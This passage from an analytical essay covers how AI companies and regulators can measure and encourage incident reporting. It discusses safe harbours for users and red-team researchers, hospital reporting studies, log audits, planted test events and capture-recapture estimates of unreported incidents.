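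A direct question does not solve the problem. If half of the ten real attackers deny it, only five will say "yes". If one respondent in 500 ticks "yes" by mistake, that adds another ten, so ten of the 15 apparent attackers will be careless respondents.

For misuse this rare, a company needs its usage records. In October 2025, OpenAI used its records to estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, a survey of 10,000 users would include 15 such people.

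Searches of chat records also produce false positives. Suppose a company searches the chats of a million users, of whom 1,000 have tried to plan an attack. Its software catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Only about 8% of the flagged users have then tried to plan an attack. Staff can correct for this by reading a random sample of flagged chats to estimate what share are real. They can't easily find out how many users the software missed, because only about one in 10,000 unflagged users would have tried to plan an attack.

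Records are also limited to what people typed into one company's product. The company still needs someone to tell it whether an attack or a suicide attempt followed, or what the same person asked a model running on their own computer.

### What a safe harbour for users should cover

Suppose a man persuades a chatbot to drop its safety warnings, follows its advice on mixing medicines and ends up in hospital. The company's report form has to collect his prompts, since other people may try the same ones. To send them, he has to believe that the company won't close his account and that its lawyers won't use the prompts against him.

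The form should first ask users what happened and how badly they were hurt, and only later how they used the chatbot. Users should be able to submit it without logging in. The company should also offer a safe harbour, promising not to ban users for past breaches of its rules that they describe honestly, not to search their accounts for other breaches because of the report, and not to use the report against them if they sue.

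Such a promise could matter a lot to him, because the company already has the conversation and could ban him whether or not he reports. Immunity matters to a pilot whose mistake is on radar for the same reason.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) invites reports of content that breaks its rules, but promises nothing to users who reveal their own breaches. It also warns that misusing the complaints process, such as by making "manifestly unfounded" complaints, may lead to action. The warning is a reasonable way to deter spam, but someone who can't prove that a chatbot harmed them may take it as a threat. OpenAI could add that it will never punish an honest mistake.

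### Outside researchers

Researchers who test AI systems often break the rules on purpose, to find out whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to sue people doing research in good faith. They also asked companies to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with an outside body, such as a university, helping to decide who qualifies. The second promise matters because a researcher who loses access halfway through a study may have nothing to publish, even if nobody sues.

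At the time, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all offered some legal protection for research into security flaws. Most of this protection did not clearly cover research into other dangers, such as harmful advice, though OpenAI had widened its protection after seeing a draft of the proposal. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers who criticised either company depended on its judgement. In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that connects companies with security researchers, published standard safe harbour terms for AI research that companies can adopt. Researchers still need to check whether a company's promise covers its models' behaviour as well as its software, and whether it protects their accounts.

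### What no company can promise

A company can't promise to keep every report confidential. It has to be free to call the police if a report reveals an imminent threat to someone's life. American law also requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. OpenAI explains in an earlier report that these may include information about the user and that the centre passes them to the police. A form should state both exceptions to confidentiality before the first question.

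A company's decision to forgive a user also doesn't bind anyone else. Prosecutors can still charge the user, a victim can sue, and a court can order the company to hand over the report.

A company that is free to forgive users still has to decide whom to exclude. Aviation's immunity excludes deliberate violations, but most people who get around a chatbot's safeguards do so deliberately, so the same rule would exclude the man with the medicines. It makes more sense to exclude people who set out to harm others, because otherwise a fraudster who expected a ban could avoid it by filing a report first. Under this rule, fraudsters would have little reason to use the form, and the company would have to learn about them from anonymous surveys, its own records and victims' reports.

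## Telling a rise in incidents from a rise in reporting

When a company makes reporting safer, it should receive more reports, which may make it look more dangerous than before. Amy Edmondson ran into this problem in hospitals. She expected well-led units to make fewer drug errors but found higher error rates in them, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper of that name.

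Investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential reports. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, and were higher in units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74). The correlation was 0.79 for errors found only through staff reports and 0.31, which could be due to chance, for errors that chart review also found.

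Good managers had apparently made staff more willing to report errors. A researcher who had not seen the error rates ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the recorded rates, with more errors recorded in the more open units. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". But Edmondson's study covered only eight units and nobody knew the true number of errors, so she could not tell whether the open units also made fewer errors.

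*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. Hospitals had higher reporting rates where staff said that management encouraged reporting, and lower rates where staff said it punished people involved in incidents. Both correlations were weak (0.26 and −0.18), but reporting rates had no detectable relationship with death rates. The researchers advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety, which English regulators were doing.

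Companies show a similar pattern. Stubben and Welch linked heavier hotline use to fewer lawsuits, and they write in NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies* that heavier use was not associated with more complaints to outside authorities. If heavier use simply reflected more wrongdoing, those complaints should have risen too.

More reports can still mean more danger. *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses* surveyed nurses in Jeddah and found that those who had reported more than 21 events were less likely to rate their workplace's safety culture highly than those who had reported none. Nurses who file that many reports may work where a lot goes wrong.

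### When the reports stop

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, how many people notice them and how many of those people speak up, so a falling count may mean that staff have become afraid to report. Australia's corporate regulator surveyed 134 companies about their whistleblower programmes, and 30 had received no reports in a year (ASIC, 2025). Six of those 30 had more than 2,500 employees. At the survey's median rate of 0.22 reports per 100 employees, a company with 2,500 employees would receive five or six reports a year on average, and a year with no reports would occur by chance less than once in 200 years.

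A laboratory with 300 engineers would average fewer than one report a year at that rate and would receive none in about half of all years, so its managers can learn almost nothing from a year without reports. ASIC also notes that some companies may have no reports because they settle problems early. It advises any company with few reports to ask whether staff know about the channel and trust it.

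### Checking reports against logs and audits

The most direct check is to look for events independently and see how many of them staff had reported. Suppose an AI company's reviewers search its agents' logs and find 60 incidents and near-misses in a year. Staff reported 40 events that year, including 12 of those 60. The next year, staff report 80. The table shows two possible explanations for the increase.

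| | First year | Second year, if staff report more | Second year, if more goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events found in logs | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Events staff reported | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Events found both ways | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Share of logged events that staff reported | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The comparison works only if the reviewers search equally hard each year. The company should also divide the number of incidents by the hours its agents ran, since more use will probably bring more incidents even if the agents are no more dangerous.

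American hospitals show how misleading a count can be without this check. The 2012 audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that hospitals had recorded about 14% of harmful events. A later audit traced 266 events from October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of them, and the auditors could not tell whether they had caught another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The share recorded had therefore risen to between 35% and 51%. But the share of patients harmed had barely changed, from 27% in 2008 to about a quarter in 2018, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. Anyone who saw only the hospitals' own counts would have concluded that harm had more than doubled. The two audits are not exactly comparable, because the later one also gave hospitals credit for events caught by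 other monitoring systems.

An audit also lets the company ask why an event went unreported. In the later hospital audit, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions.

Logs and reports may also pick up different problems. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, compared 498 harmful events from Dutch patient records with staff reports, patients' complaints and legal claims. Only 18 of the events appeared in any of these. Staff and patients had filed 422 reports about people in the sample, but most were about other things. A company that finds little overlap between its logs and reports should read the reports before it decides that staff are hiding something.

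### Near-misses, names and delays

If near-miss reports fall while reports of harm hold steady, staff may have become afraid to report. Harm is hard to hide because the person hurt may complain, whereas an engineer can usually keep quiet about a near-miss. Fear should therefore reduce near-miss reports first. Suppose a company receives 300 near-miss reports and 10 reports of harm one year, then 90 and 10 the next. If near-misses had really become that much rarer, harm would probably have fallen too.

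The ratio also depends on who reports. In the English data, pharmacies were especially likely to report events that harmed nobody, while doctors were more likely than other staff to report deaths. A company should therefore compare each team's ratio with that team's past ratios, rather than compare its security team with its model trainers.

The share of reports that are anonymous may rise as staff grow more afraid, but it is just as hard to interpret. England's National Health Service has "guardians" to whom staff can take concerns. The anonymous share of their cases fell from 17.7% in 2017 to 9.3% in 2022/23. Pressat's *Highest numbers of speaking up cases raised with Freedom to Speak* presents this fall as a sign of growing confidence. By 2024/25 the share had risen to 12%, according to *Speaking up data* from the National Guardian's Office.

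Total cases rose by 18.6% in a year, to more than 38,000, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Together with the earlier figure, this implies that the number of people who gave their names also rose, by about 15%, so the guardians gained anonymous reporters without losing named ones. The increase in reports did not mean more trust in employers, since the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025) describes declining confidence that organisations would address concerns.

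Changing the reporting channel can also change the share of reports that are anonymous. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations that use the company's software. At the median organisation, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of hotline calls and 3% of reports made in other ways, mostly in person. A company that replaces its hotline with a web form should expect more anonymous reports even if nobody is more afraid. It can also track the share of anonymous reporters who come back to read questions or check on progress, which had a median of 31% in 2025, up from 26% the year before.

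NAVEX treats the delay between an event and its report as another possible sign of fear. The median delay was 8 days overall, 15 for reports about accounting and 5 for reports about the environment, health and safety. Some of the difference must come from how long each kind of problem takes to discover, so a form should ask both when the event happened and when the person noticed it.

A shorter reporting delay can mean that hesitant people have stopped reporting, because the delay is measured only for reports that were made. Suppose five engineers usually report within two days and five others hesitate for a month. If the hesitant five stop reporting, the median delay drops to two days or less. The most recent months will also show misleadingly short delays and low counts until the slow reports arrive.

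### After a dismissal or a change in the rules

After a dismissal like those at OpenAI in October 2026, a company could compare the number of reports from the three months before and after. Suppose it falls from 40 to 28. Two such counts typically differ by about eight by chance alone, so a drop of 12 is weak evidence that the dismissal discouraged reporting. The evidence becomes much stronger if log reviewers find as many events as before, named reports and near-misses account for most of the drop, and teams that worked with the dismissed person stopped reporting while other teams did not.

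The company also has to rule out other causes. NAVEX says people reported less in past periods of economic uncertainty, including the pandemic, because they feared drawing attention to themselves. *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities*, a study of surgical departments, found that more experienced staff were more likely to have reported an incident in the past year. A laboratory that hires many newcomers may therefore see reports per person fall without anyone becoming more afraid.

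New rules can raise the count by widening what people may report. OpenAI's policy did this kind of widening in 2026, when it added a category for safety concerns. For a year, the company can also sort new reports under the old definition. If the number of reports that meet the old definition rises too, the new category can't account for the whole increase.

### Planting events

A company can also create harmless events and count how many of them staff report, as many companies already do with fake phishing emails. The company knows the true number of these events, just as researchers know the true number for the impossible statement in a crosswise survey. Suppose it puts 20 faulty results into its test records, and staff report five. It then tells the team about the test and asks for anonymous answers about which results they noticed. If people noticed ten, including the five they reported,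 then nobody saw the other ten, and training or better tools may help. People saw the remaining five but didn't report them, perhaps out of fear or for lack of time.

With only 20 events, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Planted events are also a poor measure of how serious fear affects reporting, because nobody risks much by reporting a wrong number, while a real report might mean accusing a manager. The company should tell staff in advance that it runs such tests and promise not to record who missed an event. Otherwise the tests will feel like traps, and people may trust the channel less.

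### Estimating how many events nobody found

Researchers can estimate how many events both logs and reports missed by combining the two. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

In the first year of the example, staff reported 12 of the 60 events in the logs, or 20%. If they reported the same share of all events, their 40 reports are 20% of the total:

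estimated total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Reviewers and staff know of 88 separate events, of which 48 appear only in the logs, 28 only in reports and 12 in both. Nobody found the other 112. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent formula to estimate how many deaths both official and church records had missed. For the company, that formula gives 48 × 28 / 12, which is again 112.

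The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 43. It would be 267 with three fewer matches and 160 with three more. Missing matches that exist would also inflate it. If anonymous reports are so vague that reviewers recognise only eight of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 300.

The method assumes independence, meaning that an event in the logs is no more or less likely than any other to appear in a report. Fear can break this assumption. Suppose there were another 100 events in which engineers ran agents with logging switched off, against the rules. The logs don't show these events, and the engineers are afraid to report them. The three counts are still 60, 40 and 12, so the estimate is still 200, but the true total is 300. If the two sources were independent, a total of 300 would produce about eight matches, so the 12 matches make the sources look more complete than they are.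 The company will also think that staff report 20% of events when they report about 13%.

The Belgian study *Legionnaires' disease* describes the same bias. It compared official notifications with a list from microbiologists, who also had a duty to notify the authorities, so cases on one list were probably more likely to be on the other. That would make the estimated number of cases too low and make the notification system look more complete than it was.

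Fear can also make the estimate too high. If engineers avoid reporting events that the logs record in detail, perhaps because the evidence would show who was at fault, fewer events will appear in both sources. With six matches instead of 12, the estimate would be 400. The estimate also rises if staff don't report events because they assume the logs have already recorded them.

A third source, such as customer complaints, can help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three, because with only two it is impossible to tell whether they depend on each other. But an event missing from all three still goes undetected. A company that suspects staff of hiding events from the logs should treat 200 as a minimum.

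### Rewarding managers for the count

In ASIC's survey, 61% of companies used the number of reports as a performance measure for their whistleblower programme. This is reasonable as long as nobody's pay depends on that number.

Suppose a team leader receives a bonus if the team has fewer than five incidents in a year. After the fourth, the leader has a reason to call the next one a bug, settle it in private or make clear that a report would be unwelcome. The company could then pay the bonus without learning about the incident. Even if the leader says nothing, engineers may keep quiet to protect colleagues' bonuses.

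If a company rewards high report counts, teams can split one failure into five reports or write up every typo. The near-miss ratio will look excellent, but reviewers will take longer to reach important reports. Even sincere reports may slow the system down as their number grows. As reporting reached a record level in 2025, NAVEX's median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28, though NAVEX suggests other possible causes too.

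It is safer to reward managers for what they do with reports, such as answering within a week and fixing the cause. A company could also reward them for the share of events found in a surprise audit that their team had already reported. A manager can raise that share only by getting people to report or by hiding events from the auditors, so the auditors need logs that the manager can't edit.

### What regulators could publish

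Published counts create the same incentives for whole companies. Suppose company A has 100 incidents and reports 60, while company B has 200 and reports 20. A regulator that publishes only the counts makes B look three times as safe as A. Customers and investors may then punish A for its candour, and A's lawyers are likely to advise interpreting the reporting rules more narrowly the next year.

Harmful events can go unreported even when the law requires reporting. HHS OIG found that hospitals had reported five of 15 harmful events that they had recorded and were required to report to outside authorities (*Hospitals reported few captured patient harm events to CMS and States*).

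A regulator could audit each company and publish the share of its incidents that it reports. Auditors would draw a random sample of incidents from the company's logs and other records and check how many the company had reported. Suppose company A reported 60 incidents and company B reported 20. If the audit found that A had reported 60% of its sampled incidents and B 10%, the regulator could divide each count by that rate and estimate 100 incidents at A and 200 at B. With a sample of 50 incidents, the estimate for B would be very rough, but its low reporting rate would be clear. A company could then improve its published record by reporting more of its incidents. The audit would still miss any incidents the company had kept out of its records.

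ASIC publishes typical reporting rates by industry and company size, along with the practices that go with higher rates, and writes to companies whose practices are weak. Among companies with at least 5,000 employees, the median was 0.45 reports per 100 employees where staff had regular training and 0.05 where they had none. A company can therefore see whether its own count is suspiciously low without being publicly ranked. This approach would work less well for frontier AI, because five or six developers are too few to show what is normal, and outsiders might guess which company was which.

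The regulator could still name the companies that allow audits, and publish how long each takes to fix a reported problem. It could also publish accounts of the incidents without company names, as NASA does for aviation. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues expect AI incidents to become more frequent as models improve. If companies also become more willing to report, California's annual summaries will show a single increase, and only an audited reporting rate could separate the two causes.
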